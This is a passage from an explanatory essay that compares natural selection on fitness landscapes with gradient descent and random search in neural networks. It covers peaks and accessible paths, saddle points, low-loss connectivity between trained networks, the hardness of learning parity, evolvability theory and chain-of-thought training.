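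The bound gets weaker as the large network gets wider, and guess-and-check itself can get worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model in which the network has to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. It proves that, for certain types of unit, guess-and-check gets worse with width until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent still generalizes well. With linear units, adding layers made guess-and-check better. Experiments on images gave different results, which also varied between studies. Width made little difference to random fits in Peleg and Hein's networks and helped in those of Pakman and colleagues. So the volume hypothesis seems to hold for some designs and amounts of data and not for others, which also limits its use in arguments about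 whether training would give AI systems unintended goals.

### Guessing near a pretrained model

All of these searches start without any prior training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) instead tried random guessing around the weights of a language model that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their method, RandOpt, adds random noise to all the weights up to 5,000 separate times, scores each altered model on a small set of examples and keeps the best 50. All 50 models then answer each new question, and the most common answer is used. No altered model builds on another, so this is single-step selection.

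With the same amount of training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies on tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The vote gave it an advantage, since the models trained by reinforcement learning answered only once. When Gan and Isola let the other methods vote as well, all of them improved, reaching about 79% on Countdown for one model with seven billion weights. RandOpt is also much weaker without the vote. On 500 mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 59.7% with 50 voters and 48.5% with only the best one.

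RandOpt's success depended on the model it started from. It failed on a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights, helped slightly at 0.5 billion and began to work well at around 1.5 billion. On models without pretraining, it scored close to zero at every size. Gan and Isola describe small and untrained models as a "needle in a haystack" and the surroundings of large pretrained ones as a thicket, dense with versions that are better at some task. The share of random changes that improved a model rose steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

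They found the same pattern in a small network that continues simple curves. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes made it follow a straight line. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, some random changes did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, and random changes did not improve it.

Keeping 50 models out of 5,000 means keeping the best 1%, so the useful changes cannot have been much rarer than that. The chance of guessing all the weights of a working language model from scratch is far smaller. Random guessing works here because gradient descent had already moved the weights, over a great many small, cumulative steps, to a place where a random change has a fair chance of helping.

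Some of the gains come only from formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the results of a model with three billion weights on 1,319 school mathematics problems, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a form the marking program rejected, and RandOpt corrected only the format. On another 12.3%, RandOpt turned a wrong answer into a right one. A large part of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

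Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained about the same gains without changing the weights. A language model computes a score for each candidate word before it picks the next one. Dufour and colleagues added a fixed random number to each candidate's score, which gives each copy of the model a lasting preference for some words over others, and then selected and voted as before. On the 500 mathematics problems, this raised a model with seven billion weights from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of random changes to its weights. With 5,000 draws for each method, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three.

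Voting alone explains much of the effect in strong models. The unaltered model scored 77.7% when it answered each problem 50 times with some randomness and the majority answer was used. Selection mattered more in weaker models, whose answers were too unreliable for voting alone. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that useful versions of a model lie close to the pretrained weights, and they tested nothing larger than seven billion weights. But their results remove the main reason for thinking that RandOpt needs such versions. RandOpt still depends on pretraining, because a vote can only bring out answers that the model already gives fairly often.

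Single-step selection is also wasteful here. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that testing 5,000 altered models on 200 questions each means generating a million solutions. They used earlier scores to choose each new change. In most of their comparisons, 200 guided trials produced a single model at least as good as the best of 1,000 random ones. But with stronger selection, luck also had more influence on which models were chosen. In one run, the best candidates' scores on the 200 selection questions rose from about 80% to 88%, while their accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%. On the 500 mathematics problems, the guided search left the smallest model slightly worse than it started.

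Gan and Isola also found that the gains level off as the number of guesses and the size of the model increase. They suggest that further gains may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, and that good solutions there could again be too rare to find by guessing.

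## Whether many dimensions remove local optima as an obstacle

A population on a local peak or a neural network in a local minimum is stuck only if every small change makes things worse. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 one-mutation neighbours, and a language model can have billions of weights to adjust. A single improving change among them is enough to keep the search going. Biologists have argued since the 1930s about whether having so many options means that local optima hardly matter, and machine learning researchers took up much the same argument in the 2010s.

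### Fisher's objection to Wright

When the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, he already worried that selection would carry a species up the nearest peak and leave it there, although "innumerable other peaks" would be higher. His solution was shifting balance theory, in which small groups drift across the valleys.

Ronald Fisher, a statistician and one of the founders of population genetics, had questioned the premise in a letter to Wright in 1931. According to Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, Fisher thought true peaks should be very rare because most level points on a surface with many dimensions are saddles, which rise in some directions and fall in others, like a mountain pass. If each direction from a level point is equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the rest, the chance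 that all of them lead down is one in four with two directions, about one in 1,000 with ten, and about one in 10^30 with a hundred.

Wright accepted in his reply that adding dimensions makes a continuous upward route between two points more likely. In his 1932 paper, he considered a species whose genes could combine in 10^1,000 ways. He acknowledged that a true picture of its landscape would need about 9,000 dimensions, but drew it as a two-dimensional contour map.

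Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, pointed out a potential flaw in Fisher's argument. Each level point becomes less likely to be a peak as dimensions are added, but the number of level points may grow so fast that the number of peaks rises anyway. Coyne and his colleagues otherwise agreed more with Fisher than with Wright, and found little evidence that adaptation often requires a population to drift through a valley.

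They also noticed that Wright used the word landscape in two senses, for the fitness of individual genotypes and for the average fitness of a population. The distinction matters for judging how often populations get stuck. Suppose a species of bird eats small and large seeds, and a medium bill is bad at cracking either. A bird with a medium bill is in a fitness valley. But a population whose average bill is medium contains some birds suited to each kind of seed, so its average fitness need not dip, and selection alone can move it from small bills to large ones.

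### Peaks in a random landscape

The House of Cards model is the simplest test of Fisher's argument on genotypes. It gives every genotype an independent random fitness, so that one mutation brings down whatever the parent had built. If each of L sites can hold any of a variants, a genotype has (a − 1)L neighbours. Within the group made up of a genotype and its neighbours, every member is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance that a genotype is a peak is

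1/((a − 1)L + 1),

and the expected number of peaks is

a^L/((a − 1)L + 1).

For DNA, with four possible letters at each site, this gives:

| Sites | Neighbours of each genotype | Share of genotypes that are peaks | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 3.6% | 9,400 |
| 20 | 60 | 1.6% | 1.8 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.33% | 5 × 10^57 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.033% | 4 × 10^598 |

When Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values of all the measured DHFR variants, which cover nine sites, they counted 9,342 peaks on average, in line with the first row. Fisher was therefore right that peaks become a smaller share of genotypes as dimensions are added, but their number grows very quickly. In Wright's imaginary species, only one genotype in 9,001 would be a peak, which still leaves about 10^996 peaks.

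The share of peaks falls much more slowly than the coin-toss argument suggests. With 27 neighbours, independent coin tosses would make one genotype in 134 million a peak, so a landscape of 262,144 genotypes would have 0.002 peaks on average. That is impossible, since every landscape has a highest point. The comparisons are not independent because all 27 involve the same genotype, and a very fit genotype will probably be fitter than every neighbour.

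For the same reason, peaks tend to be high. A peak with 27 neighbours is the best of 28 random values, so on average it is fitter than about 97% of all genotypes. With 3,000 neighbours, the figure is 99.97%. Extra dimensions help, but only as much as extra draws help single-step selection. A typical peak with 3,000 neighbours is as fit as the best of 3,001 genotypes drawn at random, and an astronomical number of genotypes are fitter.

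Adaptive walks on such a landscape are short. Suppose each step moves to a random fitter neighbour. The new fitness is equally likely to rank anywhere above the old one, so a typical step divides the share of genotypes that are fitter still by about e (2.7). Once that share falls to about 1/n, where n is the number of neighbours, probably no neighbour is fitter. The walk gets there after about ln n steps, which is three for 27 neighbours, eight for 3,000 and 21 for a billion.

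Extra sites also do not make the better peaks easier to reach. Li and Zhang simulated House of Cards landscapes with five to ten four-letter sites, so the largest had about a thousand times as many genotypes as the smallest. The share of walks that ended on the highest 14% of peaks stayed at about 25% at every size.

### Uphill paths that walks seldom take

Wright's concession to Fisher concerned the existence of upward routes, and mathematicians have since worked out when they exist. Take two genotypes that differ at d sites, and let β be the share of all genotypes whose fitness lies between theirs. A direct path between them has d − 1 intermediate genotypes. In a House of Cards landscape, all of these fall in the right range with probability β^(d − 1), and they come in rising order with probability 1/(d − 1)!. There are d! direct paths, so the expected number of accessible ones is

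d × β^(d − 1).

For two genotypes that differ at 100 sites, this value is 37 if β is 0.99 and 0.003 if β is 0.9. A long direct climb is likely only if it starts very near the lowest fitness and ends very near the highest.

Detours change the picture because there are vastly more of them. When paths may take detours, the chance that at least one is accessible jumps from almost zero to almost one as β passes a threshold below 1. Krug and Oros call this accessibility percolation, after the way water suddenly finds a route through a porous material once it has enough holes. For a path to the fittest genotype of all, from a starting genotype that differs from it at every site, the thresholds for very long sequences are:

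| Variants per site | Threshold for β | Random starts with an uphill path to the top | Steps per site at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 12% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.631 | 37% | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.509 | 49% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 84% | 3.2 |

The last row comes from Krug and Oros's equation for any number of variants, which assumes that every amino acid can mutate directly into every other. The genetic code does not allow this, and in their framework the threshold is higher when some changes are impossible. For more than two variants, the percentages also rely on a conjecture, supported by simulations, that a path almost certainly exists above the threshold.

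The starting genotypes that have a path to the summit are the least fit ones, because only they leave enough room below it for a long series of intermediates, each fitter than the last. With two variants per site, they are the least fit 12% of genotypes.

An uphill path to the highest peak can exist without a population ever taking it. On a House of Cards landscape with 1,000 four-letter sites, about half of the starting points have such a path, but near the threshold it takes about 1,800 steps. A random uphill walk stops after about eight steps. To stay on the long path, it would have to move to the right neighbour repeatedly, while nearly all the other available moves led to dead ends.

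The same is true of large basins of attraction. In their review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) report that with four variants per site, the average peak in a very large House of Cards landscape has a basin covering 52.8% of all genotypes. A typical genotype must therefore have accessible paths to about half of all peaks, and which one it reaches depends on chance. The median high peak in the DHFR landscape had a basin covering 69% of the network, but a random landscape comes close to that. The tiny basins of the low peaks are a better sign that selection works there.

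### Landscapes with structure

Real landscapes are smoother than random ones, but Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows that smoother landscapes do not always have more accessible summits. In the model, each site's contribution to fitness depends on that site and on K others. The easiest version to analyse divides the sites into separate blocks, gives each block its own small House of Cards landscape, and adds up the blocks' fitness contributions. A genotype is then a peak only if every block is at a peak.

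If 60 sites with two variants each form a single block, the landscape is completely random and has about 2 × 10^16 peaks. If they form 30 blocks of two, it has about 5,600 on average. But the smoother landscape is far less likely to have an uphill path to the top from the opposite genotype, which differs from the top at all 60 sites. In a block of two, the path is closed if the starting pair is fitter than both intermediates, which happens one time in three. All 30 blocks must be open, and the chance of that is (2/3)^30, or about one in 190,000. In the completely random landscape, the chance of an uphill path is on the order of one in ten. Krug and Oros show that for any fixed block size above one, the chance shrinks exponentially as sites are added, because a single closed block rules out every uphill path to the top.

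But selection does much better on the smoother landscape. In blocks where the path is open, a walk always finds the best pair. In the others, a walk from a random pair finds it half the time. On average, a walk ends with 25 of the 30 blocks at their best, and about one walk in 240 reaches the summit. In the completely random landscape, a walk ends on one of 10^16 peaks after about four steps. Whether a path to the summit exists is therefore a poor measure of how well selection does. Blocks help because each one adds to fitness separately, as each letter does in the weasel program.

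In the Rough Mount Fuji model, fitness is a random value plus a steady slope that raises fitness for each site that differs from a reference genotype. Krug and Oros report that, with enough sites, even the gentlest slope makes it nearly certain that a direct accessible path runs from the reference genotype to the opposite one. The slope also helps walks reach high peaks. In Li and Zhang's simulations of nine four-letter sites, 96.3% of walks reached the highest 14% of peaks when the random part was small compared with the slope. When the random part was twenty times larger, 26.4% did, about as many as on a landscape with no slope.

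Adding variants at each site doesn't necessarily help on such landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues' review describes a simulation study in which extra variants increased the number of accessible paths to the highest peak but reduced the share of all accessible paths that ended there.

Some fitness landscapes have many peaks that are all easy to climb. In the landscapes that Krug and Oros analyse, fitness rises along every direct path to a peak from any genotype that has only some of the peak's mutations, or has all of them and some more. This happens whenever a set of mutations always has a less favourable effect in a genotype that already carries more mutations. With ten sites, such a landscape can have up to 252 peaks. If each peak carries five mutations, fitness rises at every step in all 120 orders in which the unmutated genotype can acquire those five. The first model of this type described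 bacteria whose resistance mutations slow their growth when there is no antibiotic. The condition does not favour the highest peak, however, so a population may climb easily to a low one.

### Shared phenotypes and very long climbs

Many mutations change nothing observable, so the number of neighbouring genotypes overstates the number of real options. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, applied the House of Cards argument to neutral networks. They treated each network as a single point and gave every phenotype (the observable result of a genotype) a random fitness. If E different phenotypes lie one mutation away from some member of the network, the network is a peak with probability

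1/(E + 1).

The model of 12-letter RNA has fewer than 60 possible shapes, so E is also below 60. If fitness depends only on shape, even a network of a million sequences therefore has at least a one in 60 chance of being a peak. The formula predicted the number of peaks well in simulations of nine such systems, including models of RNA and protein folding. Networks with many neighbouring phenotypes were less often peaks, and the peaks they did form were fitter on average. Where the average E was low, an uphill route to the fittest phenotype was unlikely to exist.

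Even when a route exists, a population may wander on a plateau of equal fitness for a very long time. The review by Srivastava and colleagues gives the example of Biomorphs, a computer model of branching two-dimensional shapes. In one version of the model, accessible paths to the target shapes usually existed, but very few simulated populations reached them. In the same model, 68% of walks ended on a local peak, and the other 32% were still on a plateau after a million steps.

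Level ground is not the only cause of delay. A landscape can have a single peak, with an improving mutation available everywhere else, and still take impossibly long to climb. With three sites and two variants, for example, the eight genotypes can have this order of fitness:

000 < 001 < 011 < 010 < 110 < 111 < 101 < 100.

Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, so 100 is the only peak. A walk that always takes the smallest gain visits all eight genotypes, and a path built this way for L sites has 2^L − 1 steps. A walk that takes the largest gain goes straight from 000 to 100 here, but Artem Kaznatcheev (2019) constructed single-peaked landscapes on which taking the largest gain is also extremely slow. The review quotes his illustration of a genotype with 120 sites. Even if a new beneficial mutation spread through the whole population every second, the climb would take longer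 than the time since the Big Bang.

Srivastava and colleagues warn against applying this directly to nature, since nobody knows whether such landscapes are common there. The construction does show that a search can fail even if it can always find an improvement. Having many dimensions makes an improvement more likely to be available at each point, but it also allows much longer paths.

### Saddle points in neural network training

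Fisher's argument reappeared in machine learning in 2014, when Yann Dauphin and colleagues published *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. They argued that in networks with many weights, the typical obstacle to gradient descent was a saddle point, not the poor local minima that many researchers had feared would trap it.

Dauphin and colleagues drew on work in statistical physics instead of assuming fair coin tosses. That work had shown that in random smooth functions the odds depend on height, so a level point with a high loss almost always has some direction that leads down, while minima cluster near the lowest values. This matches the House of Cards result that a random peak is already high. The team then searched for level points in small networks trained on shrunken images, and found that the higher the loss at such a point,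 the larger the share of directions that led down from it.

Gradient descent slows down near a saddle but seldom stays there. Suppose the loss near a saddle is x² − y², where x and y are weights measured from the saddle point. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. If y starts at one millionth, it takes about 76 steps to grow to 1, and the loss hardly changes for most of that time. Gradient descent would stay at the saddle only if y were exactly 0, and the noise from random batches normally prevents that. A training run that appears to have reached a minimum may therefore be passing a saddle slowly.

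The argument from random functions is suggestive but not conclusive, because a neural network's loss is not a random function of its weights. The argument also implies only that local minima are close to the lowest loss in the landscape, and even the lowest loss may be too high for the task, as it is when the network is too small.

### Paths of low loss between trained networks

A neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10^158, equivalent versions of every solution, because reordering the units does not change the output. The number of minima, like the number of peaks in a House of Cards landscape, is not very informative. It matters more whether the minima are all good and whether regions of high loss separate them.

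In 2018 Timur Garipov and colleagues, and independently Felix Draxler and colleagues, reported that they could join separately trained networks by a path along which the loss stayed low. Garipov and colleagues needed only a single bend in the path. The low points that different training runs reach are therefore more like parts of one winding valley floor than separate pits, though the researchers had to search for these paths with an algorithm that was given both ends.

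Low loss along a straight line between two trained networks is a harder test. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network for a while, made copies, and continued training each copy on the data in a different order. If the copies separated late enough, the loss stayed low along the straight line between any two of the results. They could separate quite early, often before the training loss had fallen by half. Networks that didn't share this early stage had no low-loss straight line between them, even if they saw the data in the same order for the rest of training.

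Low loss extended well beyond the lines. Yunis also tested mixtures of many finished copies at once, and these did better than the copies themselves if the copies had separated late enough. The region between P copies can have at most P − 1 dimensions. For one small image network, Yunis trained more than 300 copies, and the region between them seemed to have the maximum number of dimensions. The differences between the copies were not negligible, since those with imperfect training accuracy got different training examples right.

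On this evidence, early training determines which broad low-loss region a network ends up in, and later training moves it within that region. Networks joined by straight lines of low loss also shared the strongest patterns in their weight matrices, which suggests that these patterns form early and later steps build on them. This is a milder form of historical dependence than in the citrate experiment, where most populations never acquired the new ability.

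### Surplus weights

Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir's *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) gives the most direct evidence that high dimension alone does not remove bad minima. They studied a network learning to imitate a small teacher network with the same number of units, so a perfect solution existed. For networks of 6 to 20 units, they proved with computer assistance that there are spurious minima, meaning local minima whose loss is higher than the lowest possible. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in a spurious minimum, and did so more often as the networks grew.

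Safran and Shamir's proof holds for any number of inputs. Each unit has one weight per input, so adding inputs can give the learner any number of weights without removing the bad minima. But when they gave the learner slightly more units than the teacher, the bad minima became far rarer.

Extra inputs add weights that must all take particular values for the learner to match the teacher. Extra units add surplus weights, because the learner can match the teacher without them, so many different combinations of weights succeed. For example, if two weights only have to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 3, the solutions form a line instead of a point. Surplus weights can also open a way around a barrier, much as a detour through a third amino acid reopened blocked paths in the protein GB1.

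Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent drives the training loss of a two-layer network to zero if the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. Their proof requires a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of examples. For a thousand examples that is at least 10^18 units, leaving out constants, so the theorem does not explain why networks of ordinary size train well. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, however, a small surplus of units was enough.

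Having many weights can be enough to keep gradient descent from getting stuck on its training examples even when the labels follow no pattern, whether or not the network then works on new examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that gradient descent could train standard image networks to fit a training set perfectly, with nearly zero loss, even after the researchers had replaced all the labels with random ones. Yunis repeated this kind of test with several designs, and one of them, a type of speech network, did not quite fit the random labels.

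The evidence on large language models is less direct, because nobody can survey all the minima of a model with billions of weights. Gan and Isola's finding that random changes improve larger pretrained models more often suggests that large models sit in wide regions of good solutions. But random changes can easily miss steep slopes. If the loss rose sharply in 1,000 directions out of a billion, only about a thousandth of the length of a random step would lie along those directions, and the step could seem harmless. The finding also describes only the area around a model that training has already made good, so it doesn't show what barriers lay on the way there.

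Adding dimensions alone helps selection on genotypes rather little. It makes peaks rarer and somewhat higher, but selection does well only where similar genotypes have similar fitness or where parts of the genotype contribute to fitness separately. Neural networks gain more from size, mainly because developers add weights that the task does not strictly need, much like the spare copy of a duplicated gene. If the task gives no credit for partial solutions, the loss can be almost flat, and extra weights then do not help because every direction is equally uninformative.

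## Learning problems that give gradient descent no partial credit

Parity is the standard example of a task that gives no credit for partial solutions. Each input is a row of n bits, and each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the network has to work out from labelled examples which k they are. If they are the 3rd, 17th and 40th of 50 bits, the label is +1 when an even number of those three are −1, and the other 47 bits are irrelevant.

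Finding all but one of the hidden bits doesn't help. If the label is the product of the 3rd, 17th and 40th bits, the product of the 3rd and 17th matches it only when the 40th is +1, which is half the time, so a network that uses only those two does no better than chance. A wrong set of three bits does equally badly whether it shares two bits with the right set or none. There are "n choose k" possible sets of k bits out of n, which is 19,600 for three bits out of 50 and about 1.3 × 10^14 for 25 out of 50.

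Parity is hard only for methods that improve by following a score. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples nearly always leave only the right one when the hidden set contains three of the 50 bits, and 55 are enough when it contains 25. Each example also amounts to an equation in 50 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving such equations, finds the hidden set in roughly 100,000 elementary steps.

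### How little information the slope carries

If the loss is the squared error, the label enters the gradient only through an average over examples of the label times a quantity the network computes from the input. The gradient can therefore favour one possible hidden set over another only if this quantity correlates more strongly with the first set's product. But the products of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so if the quantity has a mean square of 1, its squared correlations with all the candidate products add up to at most 1. With 19,600 candidates, a typical correlation is therefore at most about 1/140. With 1.3 × 10^14 candidates, it is at most about one in 11 million.

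Averaging over B random examples leaves an error of about 1/√B, so a batch needs roughly as many examples as there are candidates for the signal to stand out from the noise.

An early demonstration came from Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. They proved that at any setting of the weights,

variance of the gradient across possible targets ≤ G² / number of possible targets,

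where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The bound applies to every network design. In their experiment, any subset of the n bits could be the hidden one, and the network had a layer of 10n units, more than enough to represent the answer. It learned parities of short inputs, but did worse as the inputs got longer. At around 30 bits, with a billion possible subsets, its accuracy never rose above chance in a reasonable training time.

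The theorem concerns gradients averaged over all inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the theorem does not rule out SGD learning parity, because the gradients on individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden set. Specially built networks can use this information to learn parity, so the results below concern networks of ordinary design.

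Gradient descent can fail even when bad local minima are not the cause. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine inputs along the branches of a tree. These networks can represent parity exactly, but gradient descent cannot learn parities in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. They still proved that a local minimum has the lowest possible loss if its weights are the smallest that produce the same outputs. From any other point where the loss is not already as low as possible, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising.

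They suggest that the obstacle is an extremely flat saddle. One such saddle is the point where the network gives even odds for every input. Within a small distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With n = 64 inputs and r = 0.1, this bound is a constant times 10^−33, whereas the loss at the ordinary saddle x² − y² falls by 0.01 over the same distance. The theorem shows how flat the saddle is, but not that training runs always get stuck near it.

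### Staircases and leaps

Adding simpler terms to the target can make the hard term much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, introduced the idea with targets such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first bit, x₁, correlates with this target by itself, so gradient descent soon raises the weight on it. Once the network responds to x₁, a small weight on x₂ changes the output in a way that correlates with x₁x₂, so gradient descent raises that weight too. The network learns the third bit in the same way. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single bit correlates with it, and the network has to find all three together.

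*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) shows that a two-layer network can learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to n only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets this condition, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new bits. The condition is also sufficient, except for rare targets whose symmetries stop the learning.

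The same three researchers then measured the cost of larger jumps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a target as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are in the best possible order. By their estimate, a network that sees one new example per step needs about n^(L − 1) steps for a leap of L, or about n steps if L is 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives the following for 100 inputs:

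| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |

Adding one intermediate term makes the six-bit product about a million times quicker to learn. As with the weasel phrase in blocks, the largest gap determines the learning time. Each step also updates a weight for every input, so the total computation grows as n^L, or as n² if L is 1.

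In one experiment, the target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 of n = 100 bits. The network learned the four terms one after another, with a long plateau before each of the last three. The plateau lengths fitted the predicted n³, n³ and n⁴ steps.

The general formula is a conjecture. Abbe and his colleagues proved it for one class of targets with normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. The formula also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) shows why this assumption matters, using a target that is the sum of all n bits plus the product of half of them. Its leap is 1, because the product adds no new bits. But the network still has to learn which half to multiply, which is about as hard as learning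 a parity of n/2 bits.

### Progress behind a flat loss

Networks can learn parity if it depends on only a few hidden bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained fifteen network designs on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with the parity depending on two, three or four of them. With a suitable learning rate, each design learned every task perfectly in at least a fifth of its runs, within 100,000 steps. Several also learned the parity of three hidden bits out of 50. In most designs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

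Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that this pattern does not come from a random search that eventually succeeds by chance, although it looks like one. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, so a few of their million runs should have finished almost immediately, but none did. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples took about the same time. Widening the network would speed up a random search by trying more candidates at once, but beyond a certain width it stopped helping.

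The network instead follows a very small gradient. For a unit that switches on when the sum of its inputs is positive, the gradient for each weight depends on the average of the label times that weight's input bit, taken over the examples that switch the unit on. If the input is one of the hidden bits, multiplying by it cancels it from the label and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The unit's on/off state correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the gradient is slightly larger in magnitude for the hidden bits. When k is even, the difference is about n^(−(k − 1)/2), and roughly n^(k − 1) examples are enough to detect it. For four hidden bits out of 50, that is about 125,000 examples.

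Barak and colleagues tracked the training process exactly in a simplified network that multiplies k sums together, each over a separate group of inputs containing one hidden bit. With three hidden bits and every weight starting at 1, only the weights on the hidden bits change, and each grows at a rate equal to its own square. Such a weight reaches 2 after half of the training time, 10 after nine-tenths and 100 after 99%. Accuracy hardly improves until the signal from these weights is comparable to the noise from the other inputs. With 100 inputs in each group, accuracy stays within a percentage point of chance for about 70% of the training time, and with 10,000 inputs for about 97%.

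In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose gradually while the loss was flat, and it distinguished these runs from runs on random labels. Progress can therefore accumulate while the score is flat. But this hidden progress depends on a slope that shrinks quickly as k grows. On the larger problems, the number of steps also rose faster than a fixed power of n, and nothing in these results suggests that a network could find 25 hidden bits out of 50 this way.

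### Valiant's theory of evolvability

Natural selection cannot use a slope this faint, because a limited population cannot reliably detect tiny differences in fitness. *Evolvability* (2009), by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, builds this limit into a mathematical theory of what can evolve. The theory treats an organism as a rule that responds to n conditions in one of two ways, such as making a protein or not. For each combination of conditions, one response is best. An organism gains a point for each best response and loses one for each wrong response, and its performance is its average score.

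In each generation, a limited number of variants face a limited number of experiences. If some variants beat the current rule by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the next rule is one that does about as well as the current rule. Selection depends only on the average score, not on which responses were wrong. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any rule in the class from any starting point, with a population and a number of generations that grow no faster than a fixed power of n.

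Rules such as "respond only if conditions 1 and 4 both hold" are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose the best rule requires three particular conditions, and the organism starts by always responding. It is wrong seven times out of eight. If a mutation makes it require one irrelevant condition, it is wrong only half the time, so selection can favour this mutation at first, although a later mutation has to remove that condition.

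Parity rules are not evolvable, no matter how the organism encodes them. Valiant acknowledges that they may seem biologically unnatural, but says the theory predicts this.

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvable rules are exactly those that a learner could discover from correlations alone. Such a learner can propose any function and find out roughly how well it correlates with the right answers, but never sees an individual example. According to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), every evolvable rule can clearly be learned this way, since a variant's performance is itself a correlation. Feldman's contribution was to prove that mutation and selection can imitate any such learner.

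The theorem links evolution to gradient descent. In their 2023 work on leaps, Abbe and colleagues found that SGD's training time matched the lower limit for methods that learn from correlations. The same limit applies to a population in Valiant's model, so evolution is also slow to make a large leap. Neither process can learn a parity with many hidden bits, although SGD uses the gradient and so doesn't have to test variants one by one.

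The theory has limits as a description of nature. It distinguishes requirements that grow as a fixed power of n from those that grow exponentially, but a fixed power can still mean a very long wait. Feldman's theorem covers a single stage of evolution with one fixed ideal rule. Valiant suggests that real evolution passes through many stages, each reaching a target that earlier stages and the environment have brought within range. In Avida, the simpler logic functions brought EQU within range.

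### Intermediate steps in the training data

Developers can supply the missing partial credit by labelling the intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues tested this with sets of k small pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label for a set showed whether its number of downward slopes was even or odd. One network learned only from this label, while another also received the direction of each slope. The second learned far faster, though it trained for only 2,500 steps and the first for 20,000. The gap widened as k grew, until the first network made no progress.

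A language model can write out its intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied this in a small version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. They broke a parity of k bits into a tree of pairs. With eight hidden bits, the model first computes four products of two bits, then multiplies those in pairs, and finally multiplies the last two. If the training data contain the correct result of every step, the model provably learns any such parity in a single gradient update, from slightly more than n² examples.

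With labelled steps, the model has to find only two bits instead of k before it gets any credit. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets of 32 hidden bits out of 64, but the labels let the model find one pair at a time, from at most a few thousand candidates.

Kim and Suzuki tried this case with 100,000 examples. The model that learned only from the final answer stopped improving almost at once and gave nearly the same output for every input. The model that received the correct earlier steps while learning each new one solved the problem. A third model had to build on its own intermediate results. It got better at the steps but never predicted the final answer, because early errors spoiled everything after them. With an added check that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked, it solved the problem one level of the tree at a time.

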